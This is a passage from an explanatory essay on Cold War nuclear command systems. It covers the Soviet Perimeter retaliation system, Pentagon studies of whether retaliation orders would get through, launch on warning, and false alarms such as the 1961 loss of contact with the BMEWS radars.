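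The strongest evidence that the Soviet Union had no fully automated system by 1985 is a Central Committee document from that year, which Podvig (2006) published in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*. In it, Oleg Belyakov, the head of the committee's military industry department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Kataev apparently advised this department, and its head would hardly have asked for a system that the country already had.

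The dates are also consistent. Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, Belyakov complained in 1985, and Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the command system never operated in the automatic mode. A 1985 document alone cannot rule out a later change, but Danilevich's testimony makes one unlikely before 1990.

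One rejected design used a timer. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the leadership could have switched Perimeter on at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would have launched unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The decision to reject this design took into account the risk that nobody would be able to stop the launch, which could have happened if the leaders were dead or if a communications link had failed.

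Some specialists still disagree. Burr and Savranskaya note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) that the historian Steven Zaloga believed the automatic trigger had become operational. Blair's 1993 article is often read the same way because he wrote that the system was totally automated except for "certain mechanical procedures" performed by a small team.

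Blair and Yarynich may disagree less than they seem to. Both put people in the bunker, though Blair described their manual tasks and Yarynich stressed that they could refuse. The two are not independent sources, because Yarynich gave Blair important details about Perimeter in the early 1990s, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Podvig also thought that one of Blair's later articles confused launching a missile without its crew with deciding automatically to retaliate, which he saw as largely separate questions.

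Machines therefore probably collected the evidence and carried out the order, while people in the bunker decided whether to send it. Such a system is not fully fail-deadly, because people must still decide whether to attack after the leadership is lost.

Podvig writes that it is unknown how much autonomy the operators had in making that decision. Hoffman describes three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker. Thompson suggests that the person on duty might have been a senior minister or a 25-year-old officer with a checklist, surrounded by signs that his country had been destroyed. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

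The officers' judgement would have been most useful if they had information from outside the system's own sensors and links. If they could see only an indicator for each condition, they could refuse on moral grounds or because something seemed wrong, but they had little way to check whether the indicators were right.

### Did it calm the Soviet leaders?

Yarynich believed that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely, because a leader who was sure of retaliation could switch the system on and wait instead of firing on an uncertain warning. If the warning turned out to be a flock of geese, nothing would happen. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

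The designers had reason to worry about how a leader would behave under pressure. According to a general quoted by Burr and Savranskaya, Leonid Brezhnev trembled during a 1972 command exercise when officers asked him to push a button, and he asked his defence minister whether it was "definitely an exercise". After the United States deployed the Pershings, Soviet planners expected to have only 10 to 15 minutes between radar warning and impact.

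The argument can be put as a sum. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is real, *V* the value of being able to retaliate, and *C* the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Retaliation succeeds with probability *a* if the leader fires at once and *b* if he waits. Firing at once is the better choice only if

p(a − b)V > (1 − p)C.

Suppose that *C* equals *V* and that *a* is 90 percent. If waiting leaves only a 10 percent chance of retaliating, the leader would fire once he was more than 56 percent sure of the attack. If Perimeter raises that chance to 70 percent, he would wait until he was 83 percent sure. These numbers are invented, and a leader who thought an accidental war far worse than a failure to retaliate would need to be surer in both cases. But whatever the numbers, a better chance of retaliating later gives the leader less reason to fire now.

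The effect depends on leaders believing the system would work. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that knowledgeable Soviet officials did not trust their forces to ride out an attack and respond effectively, and preferred to strike first if war seemed certain. Perimeter would have done little to reassure a leader who shared that view.

The Soviet Union also kept improving its ability to fire quickly. Korobushin said that an order could reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and that the forces prepared to launch while enemy missiles were still in flight. Podvig says Soviet leaders instead expected to wait for explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch, partly because their radars gave too little warning to do anything else. If Podvig is right, Perimeter supported an existing policy of waiting, whereas Korobushin's account would make it insurance in case the quick launch failed.

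No Soviet leader is known to have held back because of Perimeter. Thompson reports that it served as a self-deterrent "during the hottest days of the Cold War", but he also dates its entry into service to 1985, after the most dangerous years of that decade. The calming effect is still a plausible reason for building Perimeter, and Yarynich was well placed to know what the designers intended.

### A deterrent that nobody knew about

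In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to announce it, which makes it useless as a deterrent. The same objection applies to Perimeter, which was also kept secret. George Shultz, US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson he had never heard of it. Yuli Kvitsinsky, a leading Soviet arms negotiator, said his own side had never told him about it. West Hawaii Today reports that Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity".

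The objection is right about decapitation. If an American planner thought that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation, a system he did not know about could not have changed his mind. Belyakov understood this, since his proposal for an automatic system included "a notification to the adversary". Podvig adds that officials discussed switching the system on, and announcing it, during a period of threat.

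Keeping Perimeter secret did not remove deterrence altogether. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that Soviet officials repeatedly threatened a full nuclear response to even one American weapon to convince American leaders that retaliation was inevitable, but he admitted that in a real war the Soviet leaders would have met to discuss what to do. American leaders feared Soviet retaliation without knowing how the Soviets would order it, so Perimeter could have added to deterrence only if the Americans doubted that the order would get through.

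Moscow had some reason to keep Perimeter secret. Thompson's sources feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system if they knew about it, and its radio stations and rocket silos would have been obvious targets. Secrecy also didn't reduce the system's calming effect, which depended only on Soviet leaders knowing about it. But Moscow could have announced, without revealing codes or locations, that it had a reliable way to retaliate. The United States had done something similar by making the existence of Looking Glass public.

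### Two ways to replace a dead leader

Blair saw American predelegation as a counterpart to Perimeter that relied less on equipment and more on spreading the power to order a launch. In both countries, the loss of the leadership and signs of nuclear explosions could allow someone else to order retaliation. The main differences were these:

| | Perimeter | American arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| When leaders gave permission | During a crisis or on warning | In peacetime, through standing instructions |
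| Who received it | The crew of a protected command post | Named senior commanders |
| How they recognised an attack | Sensors and monitored links | Reports, observation and attempts to make contact |
| How land-based missiles launched | By radio signal, without local crews | By crews on the ground or in aircraft |

The Soviet arrangement was dangerous for less of the time. Perimeter was off in peacetime, so a technical fault or a disobedient crew should not have been able to start a war with it. American commanders held their authority every day for decades, and one of them could have used it by mistake even when there was no crisis. But the American arrangement could survive a surprise attack that gave the president no time to act, while the Soviet leaders had to live long enough to switch Perimeter on.

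Perimeter also concentrated the risk in one crew, which could have mistakenly launched nearly every land-based missile that still worked, since Blair describes a massive salvo that bypassed commanders in the field. An American general's order had to pass through launch crews who could question it, although they were trained to carry out any order with the right codes. The United States spread the authority over several commanders, which gave it more chances to retaliate but also meant that more people might do so wrongly.

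Soviet leaders were unwilling to give field officers standing power to start a nuclear war, so they used equipment to restrict when and how a few officers could act. American leaders allowed senior officers more discretion. Thompson notes that they feared accidents and so did not build an automatic retaliation system. Judging by Akhromeyev's decision, the Soviet high command shared that fear.

### Perimeter today

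General Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty, as Ryabikhin recounts. This is the clearest official statement, but Karakayev did not say how the system worked or whether anyone had switched it on. Two years earlier, Thompson said it was still in place but "on lower alert", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*.

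In 2003 Blair wrote that the radio stations near Moscow had become vulnerable, and that a newer post at Kosvinsky, in the Urals, had restored Russia's confidence that it could retaliate. In November 2018 a former chief of staff of the Rocket Forces told the Interfax-AVN news agency that Russia had modernised Perimeter, according to the blog Russian Defense Policy. Neither man published technical details that outsiders could check.

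Podvig's February 2025 paper is more cautious. He writes that today's procedures may differ from the Soviet ones, but that the geography and short warning times that shaped them have not changed, which suggests that the basic operations are the same. Russia's official policy now mentions using nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data on a missile launch, which would allow launch on warning. Podvig thinks this may be partly meant to make an attacker less certain, and it does not show that Russia has stopped planning to retaliate after explosions.

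Perimeter returned to the news in the summer of 2025, when Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, mentioned the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with President Donald Trump. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev's remark was a threat and gave no new information about the system's condition.

There is no good evidence that Perimeter runs on artificial intelligence. Ryabikhin repeats a claim that AI software is at the centre of the system, but he calls it unconfirmed and writes that Perimeter's characteristics are unknown. No named designer or published Soviet document supports the claim. In the best descriptions, Perimeter uses sensors, monitored links, a clock and a few fixed conditions, all of which engineers could build with early-1980s electronics. Russia may have added newer software since then, but nobody has shown that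 AI has any part in the decision to retaliate.

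## Whether the orders would have got through

Outsiders cannot check whether Perimeter would work today, and they know little more about how well it would have worked in 1985. The American system is easier to judge. Between 1960 and 1981, Pentagon analysts repeatedly studied whether an order to retaliate would reach the forces, and many of their findings are now public.

The best guide to the posts, links and procedures that connected the US president to the nuclear crews is a top-secret history that the historians of the Joint Chiefs of Staff finished in July 1982. It covers this "strategic connectivity" from 1950 to 1981. Willard Webb wrote it, according to the website President and the Bomb. The Pentagon first released it with most of the text removed, then released a fuller version after an appeal (Burr, 2012, *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities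 to Nuclear Attack*).

### Thirty-five missiles

In September 1960 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group estimated how the existing command system would cope with the missiles it expected the Soviet Union to have from 1964 to 1967. It counted 14 main centres of command, from the White House down to the senior commanders' alternate posts. Wainstein and colleagues reprint its finding that about 35 missiles would give the Soviet Union a better than 90 percent chance of destroying the entire high command. Eight of the 14 centres stood beside bomber or missile forces that Soviet planners would have attacked anyway, so a general attack on the American forces would have needed only 7 to 11 extra missiles to include the command posts.

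The number of missiles the Soviet Union needed depended heavily on their accuracy. For the main national centres in and near Washington, the analysts assumed eight-megaton warheads on missiles that worked 70 percent of the time. If half the missiles landed within two nautical miles of their targets, the Soviet Union needed 43 in all to have a 90 percent chance of destroying each centre. If half landed within one mile, it needed 15, and within half a mile, 9. Even with better accuracy, it would have needed two missiles per target because some would fail, and two gave a 91 percent chance that at least one would work (1 − 0.3²). The centres made up four separate targets, so the minimum was eight missiles, one fewer than at half-mile accuracy.

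The president would have had between zero and about 25 minutes to decide, with the maximum possible only if every sensor, telephone and procedure worked perfectly. His legal successors were supposed to telephone the war room in the Pentagon if they heard or believed that he was out of action. Analysts pointed out that the war room would have to survive whatever had killed the president, and that junior successors might call before senior ones, so a single middle-ranking officer might end up choosing who held the president's powers.

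The analysts also doubted that predelegation would help much. A president could most easily write advance orders for an all-out attack, but such an attack would probably also kill the commanders who held those orders. In a smaller attack, the commanders might survive but misjudge what was happening. At most, the analysts expected a "delayed, uncoordinated, and ragged" response.

### More bad news, 1967 to 1972

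The airborne command posts and new radios of the 1960s did little to ease doubts about whether orders would get through. In 1967 the US military held a worldwide exercise, High Heels, that simulated a nuclear crisis. Commanders took a long time to reformat decisions from Washington and pass them on, and staffs were slow to process requests to release particular weapons. A review for President Nixon in 1969 concluded that the volume of messages and reports would quickly overwhelm the system.

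In 1968 the Evaluation Group judged that the Soviet Union could kill the president, the vice president and the 14 other successors within five or six minutes of launching its first missile. It argued that only some form of predelegation could give high assurance of retaliation. Presidents had been predelegating authority since the 1950s, but so secretly that the group may not have known.

In 1971 the group found that a small part of the Soviet arsenal could disable the worldwide command system. The president might have to order retaliation "virtually in the blind", because nobody could tell him quickly enough what the enemy had attacked or what damage it had done. A historian for the Joint Chiefs later called this picture "bleak but largely accurate".

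The most alarming estimate came early in 1972, when the Pentagon's assistant secretary for telecommunications reported that the Soviet Union could use less than 1 percent of its strategic forces to prevent 80 percent of the American ones from receiving the order to attack. If the United States spent about $4 billion over five to ten years, the Soviet Union would have to use 10 percent of its forces and would cut off only 50 percent of the American ones. That April the Evaluation Group added that the airborne command posts waiting on the ground needed up to 15 minutes to take off, while Soviet submarines could hit all their bases in less than 14.

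The weakness was already publicly known. In March 1972, David Packard, who had just stepped down as deputy secretary of defense, told the Washington Star that the United States might not be able to respond to a surprise attack at all.

### Command or escape

In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, called the arrangements for keeping the national leadership alive "critically deficient". If an attack came while the president was in Washington, he could command the forces until it killed him, or he could try to escape, "but not both". A Strategic Air Command study found that the Pentagon's command centre would not survive. The president's aircraft might also have failed to send the order, because it was vulnerable to the electromagnetic pulse.

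These and other studies from the 1970s found that a Soviet attack would quickly cripple the links, whether or not the United States expected it. This undercut the common reassurance that a crisis would give everyone time to disperse.

Some parts of the system improved. Warning satellites detected about 60 percent of missile launches in 1978 and 96 percent in 1980, and by 1981 the Strategic Air Command had equipped 70 percent of its bombers for satellite communications. But early in the Reagan administration another major Pentagon study, apparently the Wade Study, concluded that the system "would not provide assured support for an effective initial response".

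Hamre and colleagues were more optimistic in October 1981. They thought recent work had probably made the system good enough for a prompt, massive retaliation, and worried more about whether it could manage a long or limited war. But their judgement applies only to the equipment. They explicitly left out whether the president or a successor would be available to give the order, which the Evaluation Group had called the most uncertain step of all.

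### What the money bought

President Carter added $1.3 billion to the budget for command, control and communications. This brought new spending for 1982 to $11.2 billion according to Burr, or $13.11 billion according to President and the Bomb. Reagan's programme for 1983 exceeded $14.74 billion. These totals must cover much more than nuclear orders, because Hamre and colleagues put the cost of the strategic systems at only about $1.7 billion for 1982. Reagan made command and control the top priority among his nuclear programmes, but listed it fourth when he publicly announced his plans in 1981.

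Hamre and colleagues warned Congress that the two improvements it was trying to buy required different equipment. A faster response required better radars and large, sophisticated aircraft, while a system that could last for weeks required simple equipment that could move and hide. They estimated that maintaining the existing system for ten years would cost $13.9 billion, and that pursuing both improvements would raise this to $17.8 billion. The weapons themselves were likely to cost more than $130 billion over the first five of those years.

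By July 1984 the new systems were tougher, more numerous, more mobile and more widely dispersed, according to *Fast Track For C3I* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is close to the Air Force. The article describes what was bought but doesn't measure the chance of an order getting through. The Joint Chiefs' history stops at the end of 1981, and Burr writes that there is still no account of how far the spending reduced the weaknesses.

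### Launching before the warheads arrive

A government that expects an attack to destroy its command links can try to use them before the attack lands. With launch on warning, the order goes out while the president, the transmitters and the silos are still intact. Officials also called this "launch under attack", and the Joint Chiefs defined the two terms identically. Papers collected by the National Security Archive (2019) suggest that American planners turned to it mainly because they feared losing the silos, but the findings about command gave them another reason.

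For twenty years many senior officials resisted launching on warning. In July 1960 the planning board of the National Security Council doubted that the United States should launch missiles, which nobody could call back, on the basis of a warning system alone. The board preferred to wait until sensors detected actual hits, as Burr (2001) recounts in *Launch on Warning*. According to a witness, McNamara told a general that the country would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1968 the Strategic Air Command's planners considered a Soviet attack in which submarine-launched missiles would explode above the silos to keep the American missiles from leaving. They thought launching on warning was "the best military answer", but "politically unacceptable".

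Satellites made the idea more practical in the 1970s, since they could detect Soviet missiles almost as soon as they took off. RAND analysts estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Soviet land-based missiles took 30 minutes to arrive, which left at most 23 minutes to detect the attack, confirm it, brief the president and decide, or three minutes if a submarine missile was arriving in 10.

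Pentagon analysts set out the arguments for and against launch on warning in June 1978. It might strengthen deterrence, because Soviet planners could not be sure that the American missiles would still be in their silos when the warheads arrived. But if communications with the president failed, his authority would have to pass within minutes to a survivor who already understood the warning system. The analysts accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Defense Secretary Harold Brown supported the option for its deterrent value. A version that used only Minuteman missiles entered the war plan on 1 October 1979.

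Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, who worked on the White House national security staff, criticized the decision that autumn. He argued that the warning system was "just not good enough" to show that the missile silos were under attack. He also objected that the strike would target some conventional forces and Soviet silos that would already be empty, so it would achieve little and might provoke a major response. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first strike could destroy many of its warheads. Odom wanted the option cancelled, but his memo probably got no further than his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

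Better sensors might have answered Odom's complaint about warning. His point about the targets was more damaging, because a threat to destroy empty silos would not have frightened Soviet planners much, and this weakened the case Brown cared about most.

In mid-1981 a study for the Joint Chiefs found that launch on warning would probably fail too if the Soviet Union attacked communications first. In one scenario, with American forces already on high alert, the attack hit the command links 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile left the water. (The short time suggests a warhead exploding high overhead, since a missile would take longer to hit Washington.) No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time, and the study rated the chance of assured execution "extremely low".

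The option survived anyway. Reagan's nuclear directive, NSDD 13, ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but was meant to leave Soviet planners very unsure what the United States would do. It also required the bombers to be ready to take off on warning. In the 1980s, war planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the 1979 option. The option may well have been useful as a bluff, but it also made a false warning much more dangerous.

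### The Soviet evidence

No Soviet counterpart of these studies is public. The National Security Archive calls Soviet nuclear strategy "largely undocumented". Outsiders know about it from interviews, diplomatic conversations, American intelligence and the notes of a few insiders. The interviews confirm that Soviet officials feared decapitation, but they include no calculated probability that an order would have reached the forces.

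Some Soviet officials spoke as if neither side would wait to see whether its orders could get through after an attack. Late in 1969 Georgy Arbatov, who headed a Moscow institute that studied the United States, told an American official that on warning of an attack either side "would simply empty out its silos". The chief Soviet arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, made a similar point in April 1970. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, then asked whether governments should plan to fire missiles on the readings of fallible sensors. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer at the talks, resented the question and told an American general that he, as a military man, should know the answer.

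These remarks are weak evidence of real plans, because Arbatov was not a soldier and the others were negotiating. Later interviews suggest that Soviet planners of the time thought their warning systems were too poor for a quick launch. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet plans once those systems improved, but Podvig disagrees.

The evidence about the missiles is better. US intelligence told President Carter that up to 70 percent of the Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Podvig, using notes from Kataev's papers, gives almost the same time for a missile that had just withstood a nuclear strike, with a 90-second pause followed by a 60-second launch sequence. He thinks the necessary equipment may have arrived only in the early 1980s. But the missiles would still have needed an order and codes. The Perimeter test of November 1984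 was limited, but it is the best public evidence that these could have reached the missiles without the usual chain of command.

### Could an attacker have counted on success?

Burr suggests that American analysts' claims about the Soviet threat may have been "exaggerated or unduly alarmist". Historians know little about what Soviet planners intended to hit, and the submarines that would have had to strike first were vulnerable to American anti-submarine forces in the Atlantic. Wainstein and colleagues found that by 1972 more and more officials thought a massive surprise attack on the command posts highly unlikely. Many also assumed that in a limited war each side would spare the other's command centres.

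The Evaluation Group's 1960 estimate of 90 percent also looks too high if it means the chance of destroying every command post in a single attack. Suppose each of the 35 missiles had a 70 percent chance of working, as the group assumed for the centres in and near Washington, and every missile that worked hit its target. Spread evenly over 13 or 14 separate sites, the missiles would have destroyed every site only about half the time. The estimate makes more sense as the chance of destroying any one post.

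Even the 1972 estimate left a fifth of American strategic forces able to receive the order. The evidence suggests that for most of the Cold War, the Pentagon's analysts could not have been sure that the United States would be able to retaliate, but Soviet planners could not have ruled it out either. That uncertainty was probably enough to deter a calm attacker.

### Four questions for judging a command system

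1. Do the channels fail independently? In 1960 all the main American links to forces overseas ran through a small number of unprotected "gateway" stations, so the loss of a few sites could have silenced many channels.
2. Are the exercises realistic? High Heels revealed slow staff work and floods of messages, which a test of radios alone would have missed. A useful exercise should also come as a surprise and take some of the leaders out of play.
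3. Has anyone tested the system while it was damaged? SRI, a research institute, studied how the worldwide command system would perform after a nuclear attack so that the Joint Chiefs could make their exercises more realistic. The official methods for estimating reliability today may overstate how well the system would work in a war, according to Nautilus Institute. The results are secret, so an outsider should ask what had failed before the test began as well as what the score was.
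4. How long will it last after the first hour? Sending one order takes minutes, but finding a lawful successor, keeping control of the remaining weapons and agreeing to stop could take weeks. Donald Latham, who took charge of the Pentagon's command systems in 1985, thought they should be able to last at least six months, as the U.S. Naval Institute (1988) reported.

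## How a loss of contact could have started a war by mistake

Any plan for retaliating without national leaders has to treat a loss of contact as possible evidence of an attack. The American commanders' instructions treated it that way once an officer had tried every link, and Perimeter did so only if its sensors had also registered explosions. But most losses of contact have ordinary causes. Fishing trawlers cut the undersea cables that carried data from America's missile-warning radars, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study. In May 1961, radicals dynamited three microwave towers in the western United States and interrupted the Strategic Air Command's alert network, according to the blog Disaster-Wise (2014). The 2010 fault that cut communications with 50 Minuteman missiles lasted nearly 45 minutes, DVIDS reported.

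### The lost lines of November 1961

In late 1961 the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) had two working radar stations, at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska. Its designers expected links to fail, so they gave each station two separate routes to the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs. One route from Thule followed 1,950 miles of undersea cable to Newfoundland and then a chain of microwave relays through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador. The last of the four routes became fully operational on 15 September 1961.

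About ten weeks later, at five in the morning, lights on a signal board at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha showed that something had gone wrong with both stations. The officers on duty knew that a sensible enemy would destroy the radars first, and that missiles could then land within 15 minutes. They told their commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to check with Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too. Disaster-Wise gives the date as 24 November. The fullest early account is Fryklund's Washington Star report, *4-Minute Nightmare* (1962).

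An attack and an equipment failure both seemed unlikely. Intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations, and it estimated that the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to damage the United States and ensure its own destruction. An equipment failure seemed unlikely because the duplicated circuits were supposed to make it impossible to lose contact with the radars and Colorado Springs at the same moment. Power ordered the alert bombers at every base to move to the runways but not to take off. Contact returned after slightly more than four minutes. The command let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and 12½ minutes after Power's order, half of its bomber force was ready to take off.

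The duplicate lines all ran through one point, where the failure occurred. Disaster-Wise blames a telephone technician's error at a microwave link near Colorado Springs, while Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* blames an AT&T switch. The Pentagon would not publish the exact cause. Ray's history suggests another reason the evidence misled the officers. Equipment in Colorado Springs forwarded the radar data to Omaha, so a single failure probably cut off both the radar signals and the telephone lines, though it looked like two separate failures.

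The sources also disagree about what ended the alarm. Fryklund wrote that the lines simply came back, but according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, only a US bomber's direct contact with one of the radar stations averted a response. Fryklund's version dates from a few months after the event, but the Pentagon had a reason to leave the bomber out, because armed US flights over Greenland were secret.

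In either version, Power could reverse the step he had taken, as Pentagon officials stressed to Fryklund. Even if the bombers had taken off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order, and the country's leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. This was a good argument about bombers, but it did not apply to missiles, which nobody could call back.

### Telling a broken line from a destroyed base

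The Air Force was already having Western Union, the telegraph company, build the Bomb Alarm System to settle this kind of doubt. It reported nuclear explosions automatically. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, declared it operational on 1 September 1962, with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at Thule and Clear. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* dates the system's start to 1961, so parts of it may have been running during the November alarm, but Fryklund does not mention it.

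The sensors detected the light of a nuclear explosion, which comes in two quick flashes because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball behind a layer of hot, opaque air. Very little else produces this pattern, as computer.rip's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022) explains.

Each site had three sensors, several miles apart in a triangle, so that two could still report if the bomb destroyed the third. According to Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms*, each sensor continuously sent a tone over commercial telephone or telegraph lines to a nearby station to show that it had detected no explosion. If it detected the flash, it sent two different tones in quick sequence, and a light on the maps at the main headquarters turned red. Because light travels much faster than blast, a sensor five miles from the explosion would have had perhaps 20 seconds to report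 before the shock wave arrived.

The constant tone is what separated a broken line from a destroyed base:

| What headquarters received from a site | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The normal tone from all three sensors | The lines work and no bomb has exploded |
| One tone stops, with no flash signal | A broken line or a faulty sensor |
| A flash signal, then silence | A nuclear explosion |
| All three tones stop, with no flash signal | A fault in a shared line, or an enemy who cut the lines first |

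In the last case, the sensors could not settle the question. The design depended on the three sensors having separate lines, and the November failure had just shown how easily lines thought to be separate could run through the same point.

The Air Force was also developing a second system that combined seismic, optical and electromagnetic sensors instead of relying on light alone. A lightning strike might imitate one effect of a nuclear explosion but was unlikely to imitate them all. The prototype used four sites around Washington and was due to be fully operational at the end of 1963. By late 1962, however, officials were already reconsidering the plan to extend the system to other parts of the United States and Canada.

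Satellites do most of this work today, and according to computer.rip they can confirm an optical signal by looking for the explosion's X-rays. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US military instruction that requires the warning system to use two physically different kinds of evidence when judging a missile threat. The instruction still warns that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

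Waiting for an explosion gives better evidence of an attack than waiting for a radar signal, but it means absorbing the first strike. Some analysts thought the better evidence was worth it. A 1975 RAND report recommended that any decision to launch the land-based missiles under attack depend partly on "confirmed reports" that Soviet warheads had exploded in the American heartland, according to the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013).

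### How much one silence should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an explosion sensor can add, and how easily it can lose its value. Suppose that in a given hour there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the line fails for an ordinary reason. An attack silences the line 90 percent of the time. The chance that a silence means an attack is then

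(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.001) = 8 percent.

Now add a sensor that detects 95 percent of attacks and gives a false report once in every 10,000 silences that have an ordinary cause. If the sensor and the line fail independently, a silence together with a report makes an attack 99.9 percent likely. But suppose that one ordinary silence in ten also trips the sensor, perhaps because both depend on the same power supply. The figure drops to 46 percent. The reason is easier to see in counts over ten million such hours:

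| Evidence | Cases due to attack | Cases due to faults | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence alone | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Silence and an independent sensor report | 855 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Silence and a report, with the shared fault | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% |

The sensor detects attacks equally well in the second and third rows. The chance that an attack is real is lower in the third row only because false reports coincide with a silence a thousand times as often. An officer who believed the sensor was independent would be almost certain of an attack when the true chance was slightly less than even.

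A working sensor is also useful when it reports nothing. With these numbers, if contact is lost and the sensor reports nothing, the chance of an attack is less than half a percent. That could have calmed the officers in Omaha within seconds.

The result depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the signals arrived. A chance of one in 10,000 per hour amounts to nearly one attack a year, which is realistic only for the worst days of a crisis. If an attack were a thousand times less likely, its probability would be 46 percent even with the independent sensor. The same two signals should therefore persuade an officer much less on a quiet day than during a confrontation over Berlin. A machine with fixed conditions would treat both days alike unless somebody adjusted it.

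### The bomber that watched the radar

From the early 1960s, the Strategic Air Command also kept a nuclear-armed B-52 circling over Thule to check on the radar, as Kristensen (2004) describes in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*. If the command lost contact with the radar, the crew could look down and report by radio whether it was still there.

On 21 January 1968, about six hours into one of these flights, a fire broke out on board. The crew tried to reach the runway at Thule, but the fire destroyed the aircraft's electrical systems, and the bomber hit the sea ice seven miles west of the base. One of the seven crew members died. The conventional explosives in all four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, but safety mechanisms prevented a nuclear explosion, according to Military.com's *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland...* (2026).

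The command had lost the aircraft that monitored the radar, but nobody took the loss for an attack because the radar was still working and people at the base could see that an aircraft had crashed. If the bomber had crashed into the radar station instead, the command would have lost the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it at the same moment, a real case of the shared fault in the calculation.

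A nuclear explosion would have been even more misleading. An explosion sensor at Thule would have reported it correctly, but such sensors cannot show whose bomb went off. The Bomb Alarm System had closed in 1967, according to the museum's dates, but for much of the decade before the crash, the radar, the explosion sensors and a nuclear-armed bomber had all been in the same place.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warns that adding a backup can itself create a shared fault. Backups can also make people careless, because each person assumes someone else will catch a mistake.

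The flights to monitor the radar station at Thule were useful, but for most of a decade carrying hydrogen bombs had made them riskier without improving the monitoring. The day after the crash, the command ordered nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft, and Kristensen found that it was still planning unarmed flights to monitor Thule in 1969.

### A submarine with nobody to ask

Unlike Omaha, the Soviet submarine B-59 had no other lines to try when it lost contact. Moscow sent it towards Cuba in October 1962 with 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. On 27 October American destroyers found the boat and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow that it would use such charges as a signal, but the crew apparently never heard about it. They had been out of contact with Moscow for days, the batteries were running down, and the boat was extremely hot.

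Accounts of what happened next come from the recollections of men aboard, mostly given decades later. In the best-known version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, concluded that war had begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, happened to be travelling on B-59 and persuaded Savitsky not to fire. The boat surfaced among the American ships, which did not attack.

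Arkhipov said the greatest danger came slightly later, after the boat had surfaced and American aircraft had fired close to it. Because the witnesses disagree, it is unclear how close Savitsky came to giving an order to fire. Officers from the Soviet submarines sent to Cuba also disagreed about when they were allowed to use the torpedoes.

Whichever version is right, B-59's crew had to interpret the explosions around them without any message from Moscow. They could learn whether war had begun only by surfacing, which meant giving up their best protection if it had. Checking carried no such risk in Omaha, where it meant picking up a telephone. The boat's safety also depended on a senior officer who might easily have been aboard one of the other submarines.

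### Mistaken commanders and disobedient ones

General Power held predelegated authority during the alarm of November 1961. He could use it only if he could not reach the president or a successor, and Fryklund does not report that he lost contact with Washington. The defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs could have gone to a protected command post and taken over. If the fault had also cut the lines to Washington, the decision might have fallen to Power, and part of his evidence would have been a radar that had gone silent.

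An honest mistake by such a commander would have been harder to stop than disobedience. Locks, sealed codes and the two-person rule obstruct someone who has no valid order. They do very little to stop a valid order that a general sends in error, because the codes are correct and the crews have no better information than he does. The best protection is to hold the general to a strict condition, such as proof of a nuclear explosion, and to have a second person check that proof using a different source.

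Disobedience was a more pressing worry where the physical safeguards were poor. In the early 1960s the United States based Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, where an American officer held one of the keys needed for a launch. At a closed hearing in February 1961, Congressman Chet Holifield objected that the Italians could get the key simply by hitting the officer "with a blackjack", according to the National Security Archive. The missiles also stood in the open, where three rifle bullets could have put one out of action, and this vulnerability was an incentive to fire them early.

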